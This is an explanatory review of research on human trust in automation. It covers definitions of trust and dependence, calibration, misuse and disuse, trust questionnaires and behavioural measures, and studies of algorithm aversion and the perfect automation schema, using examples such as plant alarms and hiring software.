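# Trust in automated monitoring systems and in automated decisions about people

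## What does it mean to trust an automated monitoring system?

Trust in automation is a person's attitude towards a machine that does part of their work, especially the expectation that the machine will help when it matters. Psychologists and engineers have studied this trust in cockpits, factories and control rooms, and more recently in offices where software sorts job applications.

An operator in a chemical plant has several jobs to do at once while an alarm system monitors a reactor's temperature and sounds when it detects overheating. The operator can act on an alarm immediately, check the gauges first, or ignore it. Similarly, a manager filling a post uses software that processes every application and produces a short list. The manager can interview the people on the list, go back through the rejected applications, or set the list aside. Neither has time to do the whole job by hand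 or knows for certain whether the machine is right this time.

Most of the basic terms come from work on cases like the first. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that much later work builds on, define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. The textbook chapter *Automation* repeats a broader definition, which includes any device or system that partly or fully carries out a function that a person did or could do. Both definitions cover the alarm and the applicant software. A monitoring task is watching a process for events that call for action. Often a machine watches the process and a person watches the machine. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, describe this arrangement in British rail signalling, where a system sets the routes of trains from the timetable while signallers watch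 the screens and step in when they expect the system to make a poor choice.

Suppose the plant's alarm system makes 1,000 checks, and the reactor is overheating in 50 of them. The alarm sounds in 45 of those 50, and the five events it fails to report are misses. It also sounds in 40 of the 950 checks where nothing is wrong, and those are false alarms. Reliability is the share of cases in which the output is correct, so here it is 45 true alarms plus 910 correct silences out of 1,000, or 95.5%. A system can score high on this measure and still miss every event. An alarm with a cut wire, which never sounded, would be correct in 950 of the 1,000 checks, or 95%. Even the working alarm, which is correct in 95.5% of its checks, sounds 85 times, and 40 of those alarms, nearly half, are false.

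### Trustworthiness, trust and dependence

In ordinary speech, "I trust the alarm" can mean that the alarm is good, that the speaker feels able to count on it, or that the speaker has stopped looking at the gauges. Researchers try to distinguish these meanings. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities for which someone trusts a system. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, distinguish the qualities a system actually has from those a person perceives in it. The two can differ widely because an operator sees only signs of reliability, such as past alarms, a certificate on the wall or a colleague's complaints.

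Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent acting on their behalf, whether human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. They place trust in a chain taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator believes that an alarm has caught most past events (belief), feels that it will catch the next one (trust), plans to leave the gauges alone (intention) and then does so (behaviour). This report calls the last step dependence, meaning whether a person follows, checks or ignores a system's output. Lee and See, like most authors, call it reliance, but researchers who study alarms also use that word in a narrower sense.

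The other often-cited definition is older and comes from the study of organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. In the chain above, a willingness is an intention, one step nearer to behaviour than an attitude. Lee and See object to defining trust as an intention because workload, operators' confidence in their own skill and the effort of switching a system on also affect what people intend and do, which makes it hard to separate trust's effect from theirs.

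The two models do disagree, but the disagreement matters more for the wording of trust questionnaires than for the main point, which is that trusting is different from acting on trust in both models. Mayer and colleagues explain the difference in terms of risk. A manager can trust a junior employee without risking anything, but handing that employee an important client could lead to a large loss, so the manager does it only when trust in the employee exceeds the perceived risk.

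People can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. Another may distrust an alarm but obey it because the plant's rules require it. Mayer and colleagues describe a similar case between people, where an employee cooperates with a distrusted colleague only because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue from a review of 22 experiments on AI advice that trust ratings do not show whether people follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

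### What people trust a system for

Lee and See name three bases of trust in automation. Performance is what the system does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people now use it as intended. Lee and See matched these, in order, to ability, integrity and benevolence, the three qualities that Mayer and colleagues had identified as bases of trust in people. Ability is skill within a domain, so an excellent analyst may still be the wrong person to send to a client. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Benevolence is the wish to do that person good, apart from any profit in it.

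| Lee and See, on automation | Mayer and colleagues, on people | The plant alarm | The applicant software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Ability | It catches overheating and otherwise stays silent | It picks people who go on to do the job well |
| Process | Integrity | Its rule for sounding makes sense for this reactor | It applies criteria the manager accepts, to every applicant alike |
| Purpose | Benevolence | Its designers meant it to protect the plant and crew | Its designers meant it to serve the employer's aims in hiring |

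Mayer and colleagues argue that the three qualities can vary independently, and that a serious lack of any one may undermine trust. They also argue that predictability is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so no one will risk bringing any. Likewise, an operator who can predict that an alarm will fail whenever the humidity rises has good reason not to rely on it in wet weather.

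The two sets match less closely than it looks in the table. When another researcher lists "reliability" as a trustworthy quality, Lee and See classify it as performance, while Mayer and colleagues treat a lack of it as damaging to integrity. A consistent record can be evidence of skill or of principle, and with a machine it is hard to tell which.

Purpose is harder to apply to a machine. Mayer and colleagues restrict trust to relationships with a party that seems to act of its own will. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on rain but does not trust the weather. By that test, an alarm seems more like the weather than like a colleague. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions, but answer that its designers do and that the machine embodies their purpose. They add that people readily attribute motives to machines that talk or otherwise resemble humans. Their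 answer works well if purpose means what the system is for. It works less well for benevolence, which Mayer and colleagues tie to a personal attachment like that of a mentor to a protégé, because the engineers have usually never met the operator. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, warn that workers beside a warehouse robot tend to assume that someone designed it to keep them from harm, even if the designers never considered their safety.

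The basis of trust that matters most seems to depend on the setting. Laboratory studies have repeatedly found that reliability and competence matter most. Balfe and colleagues observed experienced signallers in four British signalling centres for 90 minutes each and compared their behaviour with their answers to a trust questionnaire. They found that the strongest dimension was understanding of the automation, which belongs under process. A plausible reason is that a safety-critical railway system already performs well for everyone, so performance explains less of why one signaller trusts it more than another. The study covers only one system in one industry, but it is a useful check on a literature that has mostly tested newcomers on simulated plants.

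### The feedback loop

Both models treat trust as part of a cycle. A person's expectations of the system shape their trust in it. Trust, along with workload, perceived risk and self-confidence, shapes their dependence on the system. That dependence leads to an outcome, and what the person sees of the outcome changes their expectations for the next round.

Hoff and Bashir's (2015) review of 127 studies, also titled *Trust in automation*, sorts the sources of trust into three layers: dispositional, situational and learned. These are roughly what the person brings, what the task and surroundings add, and what the person knows or finds out about the system. Lee and See note that someone new to a machine may have no record of its performance but a clear written statement of its purpose, so trust can begin with something like faith. Some researchers propose that people initially expect machines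 to be nearly perfect, an idea known as the perfect automation schema.

Mayer and colleagues propose that outcomes change trust indirectly, by changing perceptions of ability, integrity and benevolence. If so, the same bad outcome can damage trust in different ways, depending on how a person explains it. An operator who attributes a missed event to a weak sensor will doubt the alarm's ability. An operator who learns that the manufacturer knew about the weak sensor and didn't disclose it may also doubt the manufacturer's integrity.

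The cycle can also reinforce itself. As Lee and See describe it, an operator who distrusts a controller leaves it switched off, learns nothing about how well it works, and so has no reason to trust it more. An operator who trusts it checks it less often, misses occasional faults, and comes to trust it even more. Two people who start with only slightly different attitudes may end up with one working fully by hand and the other fully automatically. How strongly this happens depends on the machine. Even a sceptical operator can learn how accurate an alarm is, because it sounds whether or not anyone heeds it, but can judge an automatic pump controller only while it is running the pump.

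### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Trust can be too high as well as too low. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can actually do, which for a monitor mainly means how reliable it is. If an alarm is right in 90% of cases, an operator who expects 99% overtrusts it and one who expects 60% distrusts it. Lee and See add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is good when a large change in the system's capability produces a correspondingly large change in trust. Specificity is good when trust depends on the particular function and moment. For example, an operator may trust the alarm to detect overheating but not leaks, or trust it less while a sensor awaits repair.

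Poor calibration can lead to two kinds of mistaken behaviour, for which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms: misuse, which is depending on automation when one should not, and disuse, which is neglecting it when one should depend on it. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. For disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They explain that designers often set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the event is, which is how an alarm like the one in the chemical plant comes to be wrong in nearly half its warnings.

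An aid's reliability doesn't by itself determine whether a person should depend on it; how well the person would do alone matters too. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time and a person working alone is right 75% of the time. Over 200 yes-or-no judgments, the aid gets 180 right and the person 150, so a person who always ignores the aid gives up 30 correct answers through disuse. If the person is instead right 90% of the time and the aid 75%, always following the aid is misuse and leads to 30 extra errors. The same 75% aid would still help someone who was right only 60% of the time. The chapter *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treats dependence as a choice between automation and a more manual method. It traces some errors to people who misjudge the value of either option or never notice that they have a choice.

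This comparison concerns a general policy of following or ignoring the aid, but many recent studies apply a stricter standard, case by case. If the 90% aid and the 75% person make independent errors, they will agree on the right answer in 135 of the 200 judgments, agree on the wrong one in 5, and disagree in 60. The aid is right in 45 of those disagreements and the person in 15. Always siding with the aid yields 180 correct answers, but someone who could tell who was right each time would reach 195. Raees and Papangelis describe appropriate dependence as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns lawyers who use AI tools, reduces it to two rates: how often people accept correct output, and how often they catch incorrect output. Someone who always follows the 90% aid scores 100% on the first and zero on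 the second.

Whether that person has done anything wrong is debatable, because following the aid every time is the best policy available if nothing distinguishes its 20 errors from its other answers. Schlicker and colleagues similarly distinguish an accurate assessment of a system from a justified one, since a person may use every available sign sensibly and still be mistaken. In that case, fixing the problem is up to whoever can provide better signs.

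They also complain, with reason, that researchers use "calibrated trust" for different things: an accurate perception of trustworthiness, a match between trust and some property of the system, or correct decisions to accept and reject output. The second sense is hard to apply because it is unclear what degree of trust corresponds to 90% accuracy. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that in practice researchers measure calibration and appropriate dependence in largely the same way, in many cases by counting how often people follow the system. It also requires that the system's trustworthiness cause the trust, which a simple match does not guarantee. An operator who trusts a good alarm because of the maker's logo has the right level of trust by luck, and would trust the alarm just as much if it got worse.

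### Decisions about people

The manager with the short list faces a decision about a person's prospects or treatment, which people judge by its fairness as well as its accuracy. Such decisions, which include hiring, promotion and medical treatment, can be called socially loaded. The same loop of expectation, trust, dependence and outcome should apply to them, but they could change it at several points.

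The manager may start with different expectations, depending on whether selecting people seems a suitable job for a machine. The bases of trust may also differ in importance. Mayer and colleagues count a sense of justice as a sign of integrity. Justice hardly comes up with a temperature alarm, but a short list can be unfair to the people left off it even if everyone on it is capable. The risk is also distributed differently, because much of the harm from a bad list falls on applicants who had no say in whether to trust the software.

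The largest change may be in how well the person can observe the outcome. A reactor operator usually finds out whether the reactor overheated, but a hiring manager seldom learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Unfairness may also be visible only as a pattern across many lists of applicants, which the manager would have to think to compare.

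## How do researchers measure trust in automation?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. They either ask people about it or infer it from what people do with a system's output. Kohn and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found 30 measures in use. Researchers most commonly used a scale they had made up for their own study, often a single question, which makes results hard to compare.

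### The Checklist for Trust

The most widely used published questionnaire is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". Many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score.

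Jian, Bisantz and colleagues built the checklist from people's judgments about words, as they describe in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998). A journal published the work in 2000. They began with 138 words from dictionaries and older questionnaires. Seven students of linguistics or English judged these and added others, which left 96. Next, 120 people at the university rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust. Finally, 30 people compared the 30 strongest words in pairs, and a cluster analysis grouped the words by similarity. Each group became a statement; "cruel" and "harm", for example, became "The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome".

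Because of this method, the checklist's statement "The system is reliable" stands for a group of words that includes "friendship" and "love". Nobody in the study rated a machine they had used, and Jian and colleagues called the scale a proposal that still needed validation. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University collection of questionnaires, write in its entry on the checklist (2025) that the developers never reported how they turned words into statements. It is also unclear whether the developers tested the statements.

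The main dispute is whether the checklist measures one thing or two. Jian and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.95 between the words' trust ratings and their distrust ratings, and concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. But that correlation is across words, so it shows only that a word that suggests trust does not also suggest distrust. One person might still trust and distrust the same system in different respects.

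Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the checklist on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched and rated one video of an AI system working well and one of a system failing. In the failure videos, a self-driving car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, or a chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Across these ratings, the correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70. A model with two factors fitted the answers clearly better than a model with one, though it missed one of the usual standards for fit. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise against using a single overall score.

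McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors but still used one score. Both teams concede that the second factor may come from the wording, since people may respond differently to negative statements whatever the topic. Reporting two scores seems safer either way, because a middling overall score could come from someone who knows nothing about the system or from someone who trusts it for one task and distrusts it for another.

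Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the checklist also skews answers towards positive ratings, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. Because of this skew, an average of 5 out of 7 is weak evidence that people trust a system, although comparisons between groups who answer the same questions should be less affected. One item, "I am familiar with the system", correlated only weakly with the rest in McGrath and colleagues' data, which is unsurprising because people can be very familiar with a bad system.

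Twelve items are also too many to repeat often during a task. McGrath and colleagues cut the list to three, on which people rate how confident they are in the system, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. In their tests, the short form distinguished good systems from bad ones about as well as the full version. None of the items mentions integrity, although scores fell when participants read about an assistant that put paying companies at the top of its list of phone plans. This is a limitation for a hiring tool, because a low score would not show whether people doubted the tool's ability or its fairness.

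### General propensity and newer scales

Some questionnaires aim to measure the attitudes toward machines in general that people bring to a new system. McGrath and colleagues used a six-item scale with statements such as "My tendency to trust machines is high", rated from 1 to 7. An older, 20-item scale measures complacency, the tendency to assume that automation is working and needs no attention. Researchers usually give these scales before people encounter the system.

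In two studies, propensity scores predicted trust better after a system had performed well than after it had performed badly. In McGrath and colleagues' first study, propensity to trust machines correlated with trust at between 0.41 and 0.67 after good performance, and at between −0.09 and 0.15 after bad. The gap was smaller in a later study, which covered only an assistant for choosing phone plans. There the correlations with the full checklist were 0.73 after good performance and 0.47 after bad. Perhaps people rely less on their general disposition once they have a reason to distrust a particular machine. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the perfect automation schema, another disposition with its own scale, may matter more after a failure. Propensity to trust other people, which they measured separately, was mostly unrelated to trust in the systems.

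Several newer questionnaires split trust in a particular system into parts:

| Questionnaire | Items | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in Automation (TiA) | 19 | Competence, understanding, familiarity, the developers' intentions, and trust itself |
| Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) | 9 | How well people think they understand the system, and how well they think it performs |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) | 16 | Performance and moral qualities |
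| Trust in AI Scale (TAIS) | 30 | Six areas, including ability, integrity and transparency |

These scales have problems too. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) reports that two items were added to TiA after the analysis was finished, so the published tests don't cover them. TOAST measures reasons for trusting a system, so a high score is better evidence that people see the system as trustworthy than that they trust it. The MDMT was written for robots, but people can skip questions that make no sense for the machine they are rating, such as whether an alarm has moral qualities.

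Of the four, only the Trust in AI Scale was written specifically for AI. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave it to 418 people in Britain before and after they judged 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. The average score barely changed, from 3.93 to 3.89 out of 5. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, which differed in how well the AI performed. The set explained 0.2% of the variation in questionnaire scores, but 6.4% of the variation in people's ratings of individual cases. A long questionnaire about a system in general may be poor at detecting what someone learned in the past half hour.

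### Repeated ratings during a task

Researchers track changes in trust by asking one short question many times. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray asked operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant how much they trusted the automatic controller of a steam pump. Others use a slider from 0 to 100, or ask only whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since the last answer. Researchers can collect dozens of answers in a session this way, enough to plot trust over time.

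Asking people how much they trust a system may also change their answer. Kohn and colleagues warn that stopping a task for a questionnaire can alter the task and make people perform worse. In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) consider such interruptions too disruptive when people must act in real time. People who expect a trust question after every alarm may also watch the alarm more critically than usual, or stay close to their previous answer to seem consistent. Researchers could measure the size of these effects by comparing people who answer after every trial with people who answer only at the end.

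When researchers question people frequently, the answers to different questions can also be hard to tell apart. For every lesion, Ventura and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in the AI's prediction, the prediction's trustworthiness and its accuracy. The correlations between these ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. Either people do not separate these ideas without help, or they save effort by moving three similar sliders to about the same place.

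### Behavioural measures

The simplest behavioural measure is how often a person's decisions agree with a system's advice. For alarms, researchers often split this into compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which means not acting while it is silent.

A person can agree with an aid without depending on it. In the earlier example, the aid is 90% accurate and the person is 75% accurate, so they give the same answer in 140 of their 200 judgments, or 70%, even if the person never looks at the advice.

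To remove this coincidence, researchers ask people to answer first, then show them the advice and let them change their answers. They count only the 60 cases in which the first answer differed from the advice. Someone who adopts the aid's answer in 30 of them has a switching rate of 50%, although their final answers match the advice in 170 of the 200 cases, or 85%. However, answering first can itself change how much people rely on the advice. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had to commit to their own judgment before seeing AI advice relied on it less when it was wrong. Switching rates may therefore understate how much people follow advice that arrives before they have thought about the problem.

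A third approach is to record how often, or for how long, people check the system's work. Checking suggests doubt, but it also depends on how much time or effort it takes. Some experimenters deliberately impose a penalty, such as a 30-second delay, for each check. Researchers can also use eye trackers to record when people check by glancing at the part of the screen that the automation controls. Kohn and colleagues recommend eye tracking for suitable tasks, but advise against using heart rate or sweating as a main measure of trust.

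Response times are harder to interpret. A quick decision to accept advice suggests trust, but so does a slow reaction when automation fails, because a trusting operator was not ready to take over. Researchers therefore need to specify which situation they are timing before they can infer trust from speed.

Other experiments let participants choose whether their payment will depend on their own answers or the machine's. The money gives people a reason to choose carefully, and they have to compare the machine directly with themselves. But the choice is a coarse measure of trust, because someone who expects to get 75 answers right should choose the machine whether they expect it to get 80 right or 99. Someone who trusts the machine a great deal may also still choose their own answers, because they are even more confident in themselves or would rather lose money through their own mistakes.

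### Why neither kind of measure shows calibration

Researchers cannot judge calibration from a trust score without knowing the system's record. Suppose two people each report trust of 80 out of 100, but the first uses a system that is right in 95% of cases and the second uses one that is right in 60%. Subtracting to conclude that the first person undertrusts by 15 points and the second overtrusts by 20 assumes that 80 points of trust means expecting 80% correct answers.

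A 0–100 trust rating can't be read as a probability. If someone says each answer has an 80% chance of being right, researchers can check whether about 80 of every 100 such answers are right. They can't check a trust rating of 80 this way, because one person may use it to mean "fairly good" and another to mean "as much as I would ever trust a machine". People may also factor in the stakes or the maker's motives, so an operator could correctly expect an alarm to be right 95% of the time and still report trust of 50 because a single miss could kill someone. The bottom of the trust scale may not correspond to 0% accuracy either. On yes-or-no questions with equally common answers, a system that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so it may deserve a rating near 0 rather than 50.

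Rates of agreement have a similar problem. Suppose the same two people each follow their system's advice in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. What matters is which 20 they reject:

| System's reliability | Advice followed | Correct answers if the person rejects the best possible 20 | Correct answers if the person rejects the worst possible 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 of 100 | 85 | 75 |
| 60% | 80 of 100 | 80 | 40 |

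The same agreement rate can occur with anywhere from 40 to 85 correct answers, so researchers need to count acceptances of good and bad advice separately.

Researchers can measure beliefs about reliability better by asking directly, "In how many of the next 100 cases will the system be right?" They can then compare the estimate with the system's record, though it covers only one part of trust. Ventura and colleagues offered a bonus for the most accurate estimates of the AI's performance. They also compared trust ratings with several benchmarks, including accuracy (the share of all cases the AI got right) and recall (the share of melanomas it caught). People's trust seemed better or worse calibrated depending partly on the benchmark. This makes it hard to judge trust in monitoring systems. If 5% of cases were real problems, an alarm with a cut wire would score 95% on accuracy and zero on recall.

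People's own ratings cannot establish whether their trust in a system is well calibrated. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, asked 342 AI users in South Korea whether their trust matched their chosen system's performance. Those who trusted the system more also tended to rate their trust as better calibrated. As Rehman acknowledges, the survey had no independent evidence of how well the systems worked, and a user who trusted a system too much could give the same answers.

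### How closely attitude and behaviour agree

Kohn and colleagues conclude that reported trust and behaviour both respond to changes in a system's reliability but do not match each other closely. One reason is that other pressures also affect behaviour. A busy operator may follow advice they distrust because they have no time to check it, while people facing high risks tend to rely more on themselves. Kohn and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both reported trust and behaviour.

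The strongest correlations tend to come from studies of intentions. In McGrath and colleagues' first two studies, trust scores and a few other variables together explained at least 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use a system. But participants had only read a short description of the system, and they reported trust and intention in the same sitting. Agreement with both "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" is weak evidence that trust scores predict actual use.

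Daronnat and colleagues studied the behaviour of thirty people playing a game in which they shot down missiles while software agents helped them aim. Players could override the agent at any moment. A statistical model could reliably estimate players' trust ratings from how much they relied on the agent, how well they performed and how hard the round was. This suggests that researchers may be able to track trust without interrupting people to ask about it. However, because the model also used performance and difficulty, its success does not show that reliance alone would be a good substitute for asking.

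### Students, simulations and short sessions

*How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviewed 83 papers and found that many experiments did not fully build vulnerability into their design. If participants have nothing to lose, the situation does not fit Lee and See's definition of trust, and a high rating may mean only that the system seems good.

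Participants are usually students or members of online panels, and they rarely take part for long. Scharowski and colleagues' participants took about 11 minutes to watch and rate two videos. Ventura and colleagues' participants took about 34 minutes and saw pictures of someone else's skin. Such studies can show how first impressions form, and random assignment lets researchers identify causes. They don't show what happens after months of routine, when an operator knows how a machine tends to behave and answers to an employer for mistakes. A half-hour experiment also needs enough failures to analyse, whereas a real plant may go for months without overheating, so participants have more reason to stay alert than operators do.

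Experiments on decisions about people can also leave out some of the people involved. Vereschak and colleagues give the example of software that recommends applicants to a college. A committee may make the final choice together, and the applicants may never see the software. An experiment in which one person rates the tool alone doesn't capture the committee's discussion or the applicants' trust.

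## Do people expect machines to be nearly perfect, and forgive them less?

In psychology, a schema is a set of expectations that people apply to a whole class of things. The perfect automation schema is the set they supposedly apply to machines. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, who built a questionnaire to measure it, describe it as high initial expectations of automated systems combined with low forgiveness after the systems fail. This definition contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The expectation claim is that people who have not yet used a machine expect it to make fewer errors than a person would. The forgiveness claim is that people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same error.

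The forgiveness claim is hard to test because trust that starts higher can fall further. Suppose an operator expects an alarm to be right in 95 of 100 checks and a colleague to be right in 75, and then each gets 80 right. The operator should now think worse of the alarm and better of the colleague, even if he judges both by the same standard. It would be better evidence of low forgiveness if his trust in the machine ended up below his trust in an equally accurate person. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) describes the schema in this stronger form.

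Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), in *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*, offer reasons why people might expect machines to be nearly perfect and forgive them less. In their account, people see machines as invariant and built for a purpose, and other people as adaptable and fallible. Expectations of a machine start high because something built to do one job the same way every time should do it well. An error is then harder to forgive in a machine, which will presumably repeat it whenever the same situation comes up, than in a colleague, who may just have been tired and may learn from it.

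People do seem to believe that statistical models are more consistent than human forecasters but worse at learning. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants in four studies to compare the two on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). Average ratings were between 2.0 and 2.5 for weighing information consistently, and between 3.6 and 3.9 for learning from mistakes and getting better with practice. If people do improve, it makes sense to forgive them more, because an old error is then weaker evidence about future ones. But in one of these studies, 206 people made 15 forecasts with feedback and then 10 more, and their average error barely changed, from 29.1 points to 28.6.

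People may also have high expectations of machines simply because, as Lucas and colleagues suggest, those who know nothing about a machine's record focus on what they could gain by trusting it, such as an easier task or an answer they don't have.

### Predicting a machine's errors and a student's

The schema comes from three experiments that Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), an army report by Dzindolet, Beck and others on the same team, describes the procedure. Students saw about 200 photographs of terrain, each for about three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. About half of the photographs contained one.

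The experimenters told some students that they would see the judgments of a "contrast detector", a computer routine that scanned each photograph for signs of a human being. They told others that they would see the judgments of a previous participant. Both groups heard that their aid was not perfect, and then predicted how many errors it would make in 200 photographs. On average, students predicted 14.19 errors for the machine and 46.17 for the person. They thus expected the machine to be right about 93% of the time and the person about 77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

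This is good evidence for the expectation claim, but only when the machine is compared with a novice. The previous participant was another student who had glimpsed each photograph for less than a second, so 46 errors may have been a sensible guess. Lerch, Prietula and Kulik (1997) found that people trusted human experts more than an expert system, a program meant to give a specialist's advice. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) also cites studies in which people gave more weight to experts' forecasts than to algorithms'. The army report itself cites some earlier researchers who had found that people's initial expectations of automation were negative.

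Dzindolet and colleagues found that students favoured the machine over the human aid in self-reports, yet were more likely to disuse the machine. They proposed the perfect automation schema to explain this mismatch. On this account, people who expect a machine to be nearly perfect notice its errors more and take them more seriously, so they abandon an aid they had rated highly.

People could also prefer their own answers to a machine's for reasons other than distrust. In the experiments that the army report describes, students saw the aid's answers only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the aid's on ten random trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Even among students who had learned that the machine was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers. But when Dzindolet and colleagues asked for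 reasons in one experiment, only 23% of participants said they trusted the machine less than themselves. Among those with a machine, 17% said they ought to be paid for their own work, as did 44% of those with a human aid.

### Betting on a model after seeing it err

Dietvorst and colleagues more directly tested the effect of seeing errors. In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, to make 15 forecasts themselves and see the results, to do both, or to do neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten new students. Each forecast within five percentiles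 of the truth earned $1.

People who saw the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even though it was more accurate than they were. Seeing their own forecasts did not significantly reduce their willingness to bet on themselves. The researchers found the same pattern when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which they made nearly twice as much error as the model. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

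Dietvorst and colleagues ran the only direct replication of their airline result, with 1,036 participants, because similar studies before the first airline experiment had given weaker results. They found the effect again, so the first result is unlikely to have been due to chance.

Their explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing them make the same mistake. But participants' estimates of accuracy seem to complicate this explanation. The table's "before" figures come from people who had seen no forecasts, and the "after" figures from a separate group who had seen only that forecaster's results.

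| Task and measure | Forecaster | Estimate before seeing results | Estimate after seeing results | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business students: forecasts within 5 percentiles | Model | 47% | 28% | 18% |
| | Participant | 37% | 27% | 14% |
| Airline passengers (replication): states ranked exactly, out of 50 | Model | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| | Participant | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

People without experience expected the model to do better than they would themselves, which fits the claim that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, but they greatly overestimated both. With experience, their estimate for the model fell further than their estimate for themselves in the student task, but both fell by half in the airline task. Seeing the model's errors also made people's beliefs about it more accurate, though they still overestimated it.

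People misjudged how the model compared with them. In the first study, those who had seen both sets of forecasts estimated that the model's came within five percentiles of the correct answer 37% of the time and their own 32% of the time. They still thought the model was slightly more accurate, but rated their confidence in the two about equally, at 2.6 and 2.7 out of 5. Across all five studies, most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human. People seem to choose a model only when they think it is clearly better, and seeing its errors probably removes that impression. These ratings are slightly weaker evidence than they appear, because participants gave them after choosing and may have adjusted them to fit the choice.

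The student model was also not very accurate. Its forecasts were off by about 22 percentiles on average, compared with about 27 for participants. If students are spread evenly over the percentiles, someone who guesses 50 every time will be off by 25 on average. It is reasonable to lose confidence in a model with these results, but not to bet on an even worse forecaster. This objection is weaker for the airline task, where the model was off by only about four places.

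In most of these studies the human forecaster was the participant, and people may forgive themselves more than they forgive either machines or other people. In the fourth study, participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part earlier. Confidence in the model was 0.44 points lower among people who had seen only its results than among people who had seen nothing, and the same difference for the stranger was 0.32 points. In the first study, the differences were 0.55 points for the model and 0.23 for the participants themselves. The gap between model and human was therefore much smaller when the human was a stranger, though the stranger's errors were larger than the model's and arguably deserved a bigger drop in confidence. People who had seen the model err were still less likely to bet on it.

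People may also refuse algorithms because they want some control over the outcome. In Dietvorst's follow-up work, people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Slight changes do little to remove an algorithm's errors, so an inability to forgive errors is probably not the only reason people refuse algorithms.

### Following advice before seeing any errors

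Other researchers have found that people prefer advice from algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes six experiments on how people use advice for tasks such as making forecasts or numerical estimates about a picture. Laypeople followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

The two sets of experiments mostly measured different things, although Logg and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Dietvorst and colleagues. Logg and colleagues studied advice from a source whose errors people had not seen, and Dietvorst and colleagues' inexperienced participants also had more confidence in the model than in the human. The tasks differed too, because people can blend advice with their own view but must give up their own forecast entirely to bet on a model. Logg and colleagues' results therefore support the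 claim about expectations but mostly do not test the claim about forgiveness.

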